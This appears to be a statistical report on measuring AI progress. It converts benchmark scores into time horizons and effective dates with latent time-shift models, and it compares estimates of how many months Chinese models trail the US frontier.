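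The formula can also give a rough estimate of the horizon where METR's suite lacks long enough tasks to measure it. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI of 161.1 in September 2026 corresponds to a C of about 3.12 and a horizon of about 17 hours, with the 90% interval of its ECI giving 12 to 28 hours. This assumes that the formula still holds for systems much more capable than those Ho and colleagues had data on, and that changes in the index since then have not invalidated the conversion. The estimate does support the lower end of METR's range, in line with METR's view of the model.

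An R² of 0.85 still leaves room for large errors in individual cases. If the horizons in the comparison typically differed from their average by a factor of 4, the formula's predictions would typically be off by a factor of 1.7, or about 100 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. That error is acceptable for a trend over several years but serious when measuring a lag of a few months.

The agreement is good evidence that the broad ordering does not depend on one method, since METR uses human times to set difficulty and Ho and colleagues do not. It is weaker evidence about the ordering of systems released around the same time. Any two measures that rise steadily with release date will correlate strongly across several years, even if they rank systems released in the same month differently.

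Both scales will also overstate general progress, while still agreeing with each other, if training improves AI performance on checkable work faster than on other work. A program can check success on METR's tasks and on many of the mathematics and coding benchmarks in the ECI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that easy checking makes programming and mathematics natural targets for reinforcement learning.

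Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work is large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore a few hours at most, at a time when the best systems had benchmark horizons above 16 hours. Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and 9 minutes for Google's, while the horizons implied by the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Newcomers need more time for a task, 5 to 18 times as much in METR's own test, and this could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it.

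The rate of progress is harder to judge from these data. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they were doing better than that on tasks twice as long, so the horizon more than doubled in seven months. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's percentages gives about two doublings, or one every three and a half months, close to METR's recent pace. But Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

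## Latent time-shift models: giving each system an effective date

A latent time-shift model measures capability in calendar time, whereas METR measures it in hours of human work. The model gives each system an effective date, which is the date when a reference trend reaches the system's estimated capability. The system's time shift is its effective date minus its release date. If a system comes out in June but is only as capable as the trend was in February, its time shift is minus four months.

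Statisticians developed these models to study people who follow broadly similar courses on different schedules, such as children as they grow or patients with some diseases as they decline. The model aligns their schedules so that one curve can describe everyone.

### Growth spurts

A boy who is short at 13 may become a short man, or he may just have a late growth spurt. Cole, Donaldson and Ben-Shlomo (2010), in *SITAR*, separate the two explanations by fitting one average curve, h, and adjusting it to each child with three numbers:

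height at age t = size + h((t − tempo) × e^velocity)

Size moves the curve up or down and tempo moves it left or right. Velocity squeezes or stretches the age scale to account for some children passing through puberty faster than others. Tempo is positive for a child who develops late, so it has the opposite sign to a time shift.

The model was fitted to 129,508 heights of 3,245 boys at one school, measured between ages 9 and 19. The heights typically differed from the average curve by 6.6 cm. Adjusting for size reduced this to 2.3 cm, adding tempo to 1.2 cm, and adding velocity to 0.8 cm. The timing of the growth spurt typically varied by about a year from boy to boy.

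This works only because the growth curve bends. If all boys grew 5 cm a year along a straight line, a boy 5 cm below the line could be a small boy on schedule or an average boy one year late, and his height at every age would be the same in both cases. As Cole and colleagues note, size and tempo would then be indistinguishable.

### Patients with no common starting point

Alzheimer's disease is harder to put on a timeline, because it develops for many years before symptoms appear and starts at different ages. Most studies follow each patient for only a few years. Jedynak, Lang and colleagues (2012), in *A Computational Neurodegenerative Disease Progression Score*, assumed that all patients go through the same course but start at different ages and progress at different rates:

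disease score = rate × age + offset

The study used seven biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the disease such as brain volume, protein levels and memory test results. Each biomarker follows its own S-shaped curve as the disease score rises. Neither the curves nor the patients' rates and offsets are known in advance, so the algorithm fits the curves while holding the patients' scores fixed, then adjusts each patient's rate and offset while holding the curves fixed, and repeats.

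For 687 people, the resulting timeline accounted for 62% of the variation in the biomarkers, compared with 49% and 46% when either of two standard cognitive tests was used as the timeline. Combining several measures therefore helped, but the common course accounts for much less of the variation in Alzheimer's than in height during puberty, where SITAR accounts for about 99%.

*Estimating long-term multivariate progression from short-term data* (Donohue, Jacqmin-Gadda and colleagues, 2014) gives each patient a time shift but no separate rate of progression. To estimate the shift, the algorithm finds the time at which each common curve reaches the patient's measured value, then averages the differences between those times and the visit times. It was tested on 100 simulated patients, each observed for two units of time, with shifts spread over ten units. It recovered the long-term curves well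 and the individual shifts approximately.

The Bayesian version of this approach, the latent time joint mixed-effects model, gives each person one time shift that applies to all of that person's measurements (*Bayesian latent time joint mixed effect models for multicohort longitudinal data*, 2017). In *Bayesian latent time joint mixed-effects model of progression* (2018), Li, Iddi and colleagues applied the model to 16 measures of Alzheimer's disease.

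Like item response theory (IRT), these models estimate a hidden quantity from many measurements. According to *Statistical Disease Progression Modeling in Alzheimer Disease*, the difference is that a disease model requires the disease to advance as time passes, whereas a conventional IRT model does not.

### The derivation for AI systems

The ECI comes from an IRT model without dates. Replacing capability in its formula with a path through time gives a time-shift model:

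expected score = σ(slope × (h(t + δ) − difficulty))

Here t is the system's release date, δ is its time shift and t + δ is its effective date. The common path, h, gives the reference trend's capability at each date. A system with a positive δ is ahead of the trend.

Suppose the path is a straight line, h(s) = a + rs, where r is the rate of progress and a is the trend's capability at date zero. A system with capability C then satisfies a + r(t + δ) = C, so

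δ = (C − a)/r − t

The term (C − a)/r is the effective date. The time shift also equals (C − (a + rt))/r, the system's distance above or below the trend on its release day, divided by the rate of progress.

With a straight path, the model therefore just restates latent capability in units of time, so effective dates rank systems in the same order as C. Time shifts can rank them differently because they measure how advanced a system was for its release date.

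Ho and colleagues make a similar conversion informally. The ten best models in their data are within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at their frontier rate.

### GPT-5.5's effective date

GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0 by definition, and OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. A line through that point rising by 14 points a year, the recent frontier rate, reaches 159.9 on 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.7 in Epoch AI's September table, about 1.3 points below the line. At 14 points a year, that gap is 0.09 years, so GPT-5.5 has a time shift of about minus one month and an effective date of 21 March 2026.

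The next table repeats the calculation for GPT-5.5 Pro and for Meta's three Muse Spark models.

| System | Release date | ECI | Line on that date | Effective date | Time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 159.4 | mid-October 2025 | −5.8 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | 159.9 | late March 2026 | −1.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.9 | early June 2026 | +1.5 months |
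| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | 162.9 | late November 2025 | −7.3 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 163.9 | mid-December 2025 | −7.5 months |

GPT-5.5's time shift is too small to show that the model was behind the trend. The 90% interval for its ECI, 156.4 to 161.5, converts to a shift of −3.0 to +1.3 months, even before allowing for uncertainty in the trend line.

A system can also have a negative time shift when no earlier system matched its score, because the time shift compares it with a trend line that can run above all earlier systems. GPT-5.5 was a month behind the line, but it scored slightly higher than every system in the table released before it, the best of which was GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. Its lag behind the actual frontier, which compares it only with earlier systems, was therefore zero.

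### What one release can and cannot determine

Researchers can see patients move along the common path by measuring them repeatedly. Jedynak and colleagues prove that their model needs at least two visits per patient on at least one biomarker, since one visit can't determine both a rate and an offset. A released AI model stays fixed, so testing GPT-5.5 again a year later would make its estimated capability more precise but wouldn't move it along the path.

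The scores of a single model can therefore determine only its effective date, t + δ. If we record its release a month later and reduce δ by a month, every predicted score stays the same. Without further assumptions, the release date does not affect the fit.

The path has the same problem. If δ can take any value, almost any rising curve will fit the scores equally well, because the model can move each system to the date at which the curve matches its capability. To tie effective dates to the calendar, the model needs a prior on δ, such as a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of four months. The release date enters the model only through this prior. With a straight path rising 14 points a year, the prior is equivalent to expecting about two-thirds of systems to have an ECI within about 4.7 points of the line.

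Medical models sometimes use a diagnosis in a similar way. *Disease progression model anchored around clinical diagnosis in longitudinal cohorts* (2023) ties its timeline to the date of diagnosis. That date is useful but, like a release date, can be ambiguous. *Bayesian latent time joint mixed effect models for multicohort longitudinal data* points out that doctors may disagree about when a patient has dementia.

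The centre of the prior matters as much as its width. Donohue and colleagues require the patients' shifts to average zero, so the common curve describes a typical patient. A line through record-setting AI systems runs ahead of the typical release. Only four of the nearly 80 systems released since GPT-5 in Epoch AI's table are above the line Epoch fits to the frontier. With that line as the common curve, a prior centred on zero would make most of the others look too capable. Either the curve should run through typical releases, or the prior should be centred several months behind the frontier.

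A developer resembles a patient more than a single model does, because it releases new models over time. The time-shift model can give each developer its own shift, plus a smaller deviation for each release. Meta's three Muse Spark models have an average shift of about minus seven months. If Meta released a fourth model, using this shift with the release date would give a better estimate of its capability before testing than the release date alone.

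### How the prior shrinks an estimate

A Bayesian fit combines the time shift suggested by the scores with the one expected under the prior. When both have normal distributions, the result is a weighted average:

combined shift = w × shift from scores + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = (prior standard deviation)² / ((prior standard deviation)² + (standard error)²)

Suppose a system's scores place it 8 months behind the trend with a standard error of 4 months, and the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 months. Then w is 16/(16 + 16), or one half, and the combined estimate is 4 months behind the trend. This pull toward the prior mean is called shrinkage. The uncertainty falls from 4 months to about 2.8.

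Better testing reduces the shrinkage. If the standard error were 1 month, the same system would be estimated at 7.5 months behind. The choice of prior can matter just as much. With the original standard error of 4 months and a prior centred on 6 months behind, the combined estimate is 7 months behind.

Growth studies rely on shrinkage when they have little data about a child. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Infant Growth* uses SITAR for infants with as few as one recorded weight, and the curves of infants with fewer weights are closer to the average curve. Shrinkage is often sensible for an AI system with only a few benchmark scores, since an extreme estimate from little data is likely to be partly luck. But it will also make an exceptional system look closer to average than it is until more results arrive.

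Pooling several releases gives the scores more weight. Suppose three models from one developer are each 8 months behind with a standard error of 4 months, and the errors are independent. The standard error of their average is 2.3 months, so w rises to 0.75 and the developer's shift is 6 months behind instead of 4. A developer's models are often tested on the same benchmarks, so their errors are not fully independent and pooling helps less.

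### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that all systems follow one path, so a system with an effective date of March 2025 should score about as well on every benchmark as the trend did in March 2025. But real systems have uneven strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the system's effective date is five months later in mathematics than in software engineering, and a single date is an average of the two.

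*Estimating the time course of biomarker changes in Alzheimer's disease* tests this assumption by checking its estimated disease times against cognitive tests and biomarkers left out of the fit. A similar test for AI would estimate effective dates from some benchmarks and use them to predict scores on the others. Donohue and colleagues also limited one analysis to people with abnormal amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's, because people without the disease could not provide information about its course. Small AI models raise a similar question, because a model like GPT-5 nano, which has an effective date of December 2024, may have a different mix of strengths from the leading models of that month.

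A straight path also assumes a steady rate of progress, which patients do not always have. Jedynak and colleagues found that patients at later stages progressed faster, and they acknowledge that a constant rate may be too simple for people who already have dementia. *Joint model with latent disease age* (2024) gives each patient a personal rate as well as a time shift.

The Muse Spark models show why a developer might need its own rate. They gained 2.6 ECI points in 119 days, or about 8 points a year. At that pace, their effective date advances only 0.57 months per calendar month, so Meta's shift becomes more negative over time. A single shift of minus seven months would be too pessimistic for the first model and probably too optimistic for the next one. But three releases in four months are weak evidence about a developer's long-run rate, and the first model's ECI has an interval almost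 six points wide.

If the effective date is estimated from scores alone, an error in the release date passes directly into the time shift. With a prior, part of the error also affects the effective date. In the example where w is one half, recording a release six weeks too late moves the effective date three weeks later, so the system looks both more capable and further behind.

### When progress stalls

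The time shift is the difference in capability divided by the rate of progress. If capability rises by r ECI points a year, one point corresponds to 12/r months. That is less than a month at 14 points a year and two months at 6. As the rate approaches zero, the number of months per point grows without limit.

This nearly happened between March 2023 and February 2024. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, the next record-setter in Epoch AI's table, has 126.5, so the frontier rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year. Claude 3 Sonnet, released the same day as Opus, scored 6.7 points lower. At that rate of progress, Sonnet would be 20 years behind Opus, but at 6 points a year, the average rate for non-reasoning models, it would be 13 months behind.

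A prior on δ prevents such absurd values by pulling the effective date toward the release date. Sonnet's ECI has a standard error of about 3 points, which is equivalent to more than nine years of progress at the stalled rate. With a prior standard deviation of four months, the scores therefore get a weight of about 0.1%, and the estimate shrinks from 20 years behind to nine days behind. The resulting effective date depends almost entirely on the release date and very little on the scores.

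Fitting one line over a longer period avoids dividing by a very small rate of progress, but the stall then appears as time shifts of individual systems. On Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, GPT-4 was six months ahead of the trend and Claude 3 Opus was five months behind. But Opus was better than any system released before it, so if progress really did pause, it isn't useful to call Opus late.

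### Why a later trend can be circular

If a model uses release dates to estimate capabilities, a chart of those capabilities against release date will partly reproduce the model's own assumptions. With a straight path and a prior centred on zero, each estimated capability is

w × capability from scores + (1 − w) × (a + rt)

If w is the same for all systems, a line fitted to these estimates has the slope

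w × rate in the scores + (1 − w) × r

If the assumed rate r is 14 points a year, the true rate is 6, and w is one half, the fitted trend will rise by 10 points a year. If capability had not improved, the trend would still rise by 7. The estimates would also be half as far from the assumed line as estimates based on the scores alone, so the trend would look more regular than it is.

w is lower for poorly tested systems, so the line has more influence on their estimates. With a prior standard deviation of four months and a line rising 14 points a year, w is about 0.9 for GPT-5.5 but only 0.43 for LLaMA-7B, whose ECI is much less certain. More than half of LLaMA-7B's estimate would come from the assumed trend, and the early part of a historical chart, where the data are weakest, would depend on that trend most.

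Researchers can reduce the problem by estimating r in the same fit instead of choosing it in advance. The slope then comes from the data, but assuming a straight path still pulls the systems' estimates towards a line and can hide a change in the rate of progress. Fitting a second trend to the estimates afterwards adds no new evidence, and its error bars will be too narrow if researchers treat the estimates as independent measurements.

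Jedynak and colleagues deliberately avoided shrinkage by estimating each patient's rate and offset without a common prior, because other researchers might later use the disease score in their own analyses. For the same reason, capability scores fitted without dates, such as the ECI, are better suited to measuring progress over time. A date-informed prior is more useful for estimating how capable a new or poorly tested system is likely to be.

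## CAISI's estimates of how many months Chinese models trail

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones. It first estimates each model's capability from test results alone, then calculates the lag by comparing the release dates of models with matching capability. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months.

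CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its earlier evaluations compared models one benchmark at a time, which did not settle how far Chinese models trailed. For example, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 93% on competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. On the hacking challenges in Cybench, it scored 40%, below the 47% of Claude Opus 4, which was already more than five months old. The mathematics result suggests no lag, while the hacking result suggests a lag of more than five months.

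### One score from many tasks

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI now fits the logistic model to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Each task has its own difficulty, but all tasks share one slope, whereas the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have separate slopes. CAISI weights five domains equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. Its chart of capability over time uses 16 benchmarks and 35 models, but its main comparison of current models uses nine benchmarks.

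CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. The last column of the table applies the formula to a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

| Model | Score (95% interval) | Odds relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chance on the example task |
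|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 43% |

The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, not to scores on a whole benchmark. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scores 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%. The odds for these scores differ by a factor of only 5, because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve or both nearly always fail.

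### How a match with GPT-5 becomes eight months

On CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, so the lag is about eight months. CAISI also fits one trend line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones, and the two lines are roughly eight months apart.

The lag has to start from the release of a model that was at the frontier when it came out. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also close in capability to GPT-5.4 mini, but that is a small, cheap model that was far behind the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2026. Counting from that date would give a lag of about one month. CAISI uses GPT-5.4 mini only to compare costs.

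Statistical error in DeepSeek V4 Pro's score has little effect on its estimated lag, and the choice of tests matters much more. The frontier score rose from about 800 points with GPT-5 to 1260 with GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. At that pace, the uncertainty of 28 points either way in the model's score changes the lag by about two weeks either way.

### Why DeepSeek's results implied two months

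DeepSeek's technical report shows V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI's own scores also show the models roughly level on some benchmarks, but far apart on others.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
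| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 score about the same on the lower six benchmarks, averaging 88% and 87%, but on the upper three DeepSeek V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. A developer that published only results like those on the lower six could fairly describe the two models as level.

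The mathematics benchmarks are too easy to separate these models. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 97% of a set of similarly difficult problems, a model with 14 times its odds of success should solve 99.8%. That difference of 2.8 percentage points is less than one problem on the OTIS-AIME benchmark, which has 30 problems, each counting for 3.3 points. In an equal-slope model, the statistical information from one task is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.03 when p is 97%, so about eight of the easy tasks provide as much information about a model's ability as one of the hard ones.

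The upper three benchmarks are harder, and developers have less access to two of them. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen them. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, but like PortBench it requires a model to work through many steps with tools.

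Tuning to public benchmarks could therefore explain part of the pattern. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a mild form of this as standard in the industry, where many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The two software benchmarks fit this explanation, since DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 0.28 in log-odds on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 0.65 on the private PortBench. But the benchmarks test different skills, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may be worse at rewriting programs than at fixing them.

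### How much depends on a few tests

Critics can object that CAISI is part of the US government and found American models ahead partly on tests that outsiders cannot run. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. This rules out picking benchmarks for their results, but the set can still favour the strengths of one country's models. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

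CAISI weights domains equally, which gives a few benchmarks a lot of influence. When all models attempt the same tasks and every task has the same slope, a model's rank depends only on its weighted average score. With CAISI's weights, GPT-5.5 averages 83% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cybersecurity accounts for 7.8 of the 20 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and abstract reasoning accounts for 6.6. Each of these domains has only one benchmark, so two of the nine benchmarks account for 72% of the gap.

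DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32% on the hacking challenges is an estimate, because CAISI ran it on only some of them and used the IRT model to infer its score on the full set. The estimate could be off by several points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 70%, nearly as much as GPT-5.5 scored, to reach the same weighted average as Opus 4.6.

Dropping any one of the nine benchmarks also leaves DeepSeek V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6. Dropping both the hacking challenges and the puzzles shrinks its deficit from 8 points to 2. A flaw in any one test therefore probably wouldn't overturn the finding that it was more than two months behind, but the eight-month figure depends heavily on including hard tests of hacking and abstract reasoning.

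### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, for which CAISI fits a separate IRT model, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai placed its own model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would make the lag two months at most. But CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

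Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from CAISI's change of tests. The July set has no abstract-reasoning benchmark, although ARC-AGI-2 had contributed a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5. It adds ExploitBench, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has no score. On the eight benchmarks on which both Chinese models were tested, GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 points on the hacking challenges and is within about 2 points of it on everything else. Yet CAISI matched the two with American models released four months apart, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

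According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on short cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier. The institute also tested models on a much longer task, a simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

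Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity and does not estimate the model's lag in months. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, so Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity score comes from one benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider uncertainty interval than other models' scores.

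That benchmark, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

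The simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it six and seven times.

In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench, higher than Kimi K3. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 12 weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by at least 12 weeks on this benchmark.

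### Epoch AI's figures: seven months and four

Epoch AI used the ECI to compare the best Chinese and American models on each day from 2023 to about December 2025. The Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The gap was largest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

A lag averaged over every day tends to be longer than one measured on release day. While the best Chinese model stays the same, its lag grows by one day every day. If a country releases a new best model every three months, and each is six months behind at release, the lag rises from six months to nine before each new release and averages seven and a half. CAISI's lags for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are release-day figures.

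Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of only four months from January to May 2026, compared with the seven-month average for Chinese models. Measuring open-weight models instead of Chinese ones explains little of the difference, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. The two averages cover different periods, and the seven-month average includes the long time it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4. Epoch AI also used a different rule to decide when a model had caught up.

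Over the same five months, the best open-weight model was on average 8 ECI points behind the frontier (90% interval 7 to 11). The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months, not four. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the source of the three-month difference. Its ECI of 151.6, in the edition that Epoch AI used, falls between those of GPT-5 (150.0) and the next clear advance, Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

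| Rule | Start of the lag | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | 24 September 2025, when the line reaches 151.6 | 6.8 months |
| Actual releases, by estimated score | 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro passed 151.6 | 5.0 months |
| Actual releases, if Kimi K2.6 counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex passed GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.4 months |

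The straight line and the calculation with 14 points a year both treat progress as continuous. Counting from actual releases gives a shorter lag, because the frontier stayed near GPT-5's level until Gemini 3 Pro came out.

The last row illustrates Epoch AI's allowance for uncertainty. An open-weight model counts as matching any earlier leader that it beats in at least 5% of refits to resampled data. GPT-5.2 Pro has an ECI of 154.2, which is 2.6 points above Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5% of the refits, the lag starts only when a model better than GPT-5.2 Pro appears.

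Across the whole period, the allowance shortens the average lag from six months to four. The remaining one-month difference, between six and seven, is about what one would expect from counting actual releases instead of using a line. The data therefore can't rule out a lag as short as four months, but six or seven months is a better estimate.

CAISI and Epoch AI also measure the lag from different dates when a model exactly matches an earlier leader. CAISI counts from the day GPT-5 came out, which puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Epoch AI counts from the last day the frontier was still at that level. On the ECI, the frontier stayed at GPT-5's level until 18 November 2025, so the same match would give a lag of about five months.

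### Several lags for the same model

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's general lag from two indexes. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI for the model, so scaling01 computed a preliminary one of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from early benchmark results, some of them Moonshot's own. The table compares these lags with those of GLM-5.2.

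| Model | Measure | Closest American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | none needed | 2.9 months |
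| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI, trend lines | none needed | 6.1 months |

For Kimi K3, switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the ECI adds about three months to the lag, whichever way scaling01 calculates it. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. The ECI includes FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Calculating the lag from trend lines instead of neighbouring models adds one to two months, because Kimi K3 did better than the earlier Chinese models that determine most of the Chinese line. If later Chinese models do equally well, the shorter lag estimates will prove more accurate.

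A model's rank on an index can change even faster than its estimated lag. In July, Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it was ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, so new releases don't account for all of that gap.

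Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is the range Epoch AI had reported for GLM-5.3 on its cybersecurity index, so it may not describe general capability. The article's headline figure of "up to nine months" is a projection of how large the gap could become if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to the output of American models.

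Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis that compares scores on one benchmark, LiveBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. In the same analysis, the gap was 15% early in the year and 9% in May. Such a gap can shrink even if the trailing models aren't catching up, because leading models' scores converge as they approach full marks.

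The size of the lag matters in the debate about slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

All the lags in the table are backward-looking, but Amodei's argument depends on how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's frontier. scaling01 extends the trend of Chinese models on the ECI and expects them to match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it (90% interval 8.7 to 14.4 months). That is nearly twice the backward-looking lag of 6.1 months on the same index, because Chinese models' scores are rising more slowly than those of American models.

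## The 2024 acceleration: what a change of slope can show

Converting a capability gap into months requires a rate of progress, and that rate may have roughly doubled in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI ran a similar test on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using models released up to December 2025, and found a rise of 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. Epoch AI calls this a 90% acceleration, although the second published rate is 87% higher than the first. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

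Ho and colleagues' rates convert to about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Their results and the ECI's are not independent, because both scales use the same formula and much of the same data. METR's horizons come from different tasks, so they are a better check.

### Fitting a line with one bend

The test fits a line with a single bend to the models that set a record when they came out:

capability = a + r × t + c × max(0, t − T)

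Here t is the release date and T is the date of the break. The last term is zero until T, so capability rises at a rate of r before the break and r + c after it, and the two parts of the line meet at T. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for T, fitted the line for each, and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more parameters to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both. The AIC values amount to odds of 13.5 to 1 in its favour, but with only 17 record-setting models, the usual correction for small samples would reduce these to less than 4 to 1.

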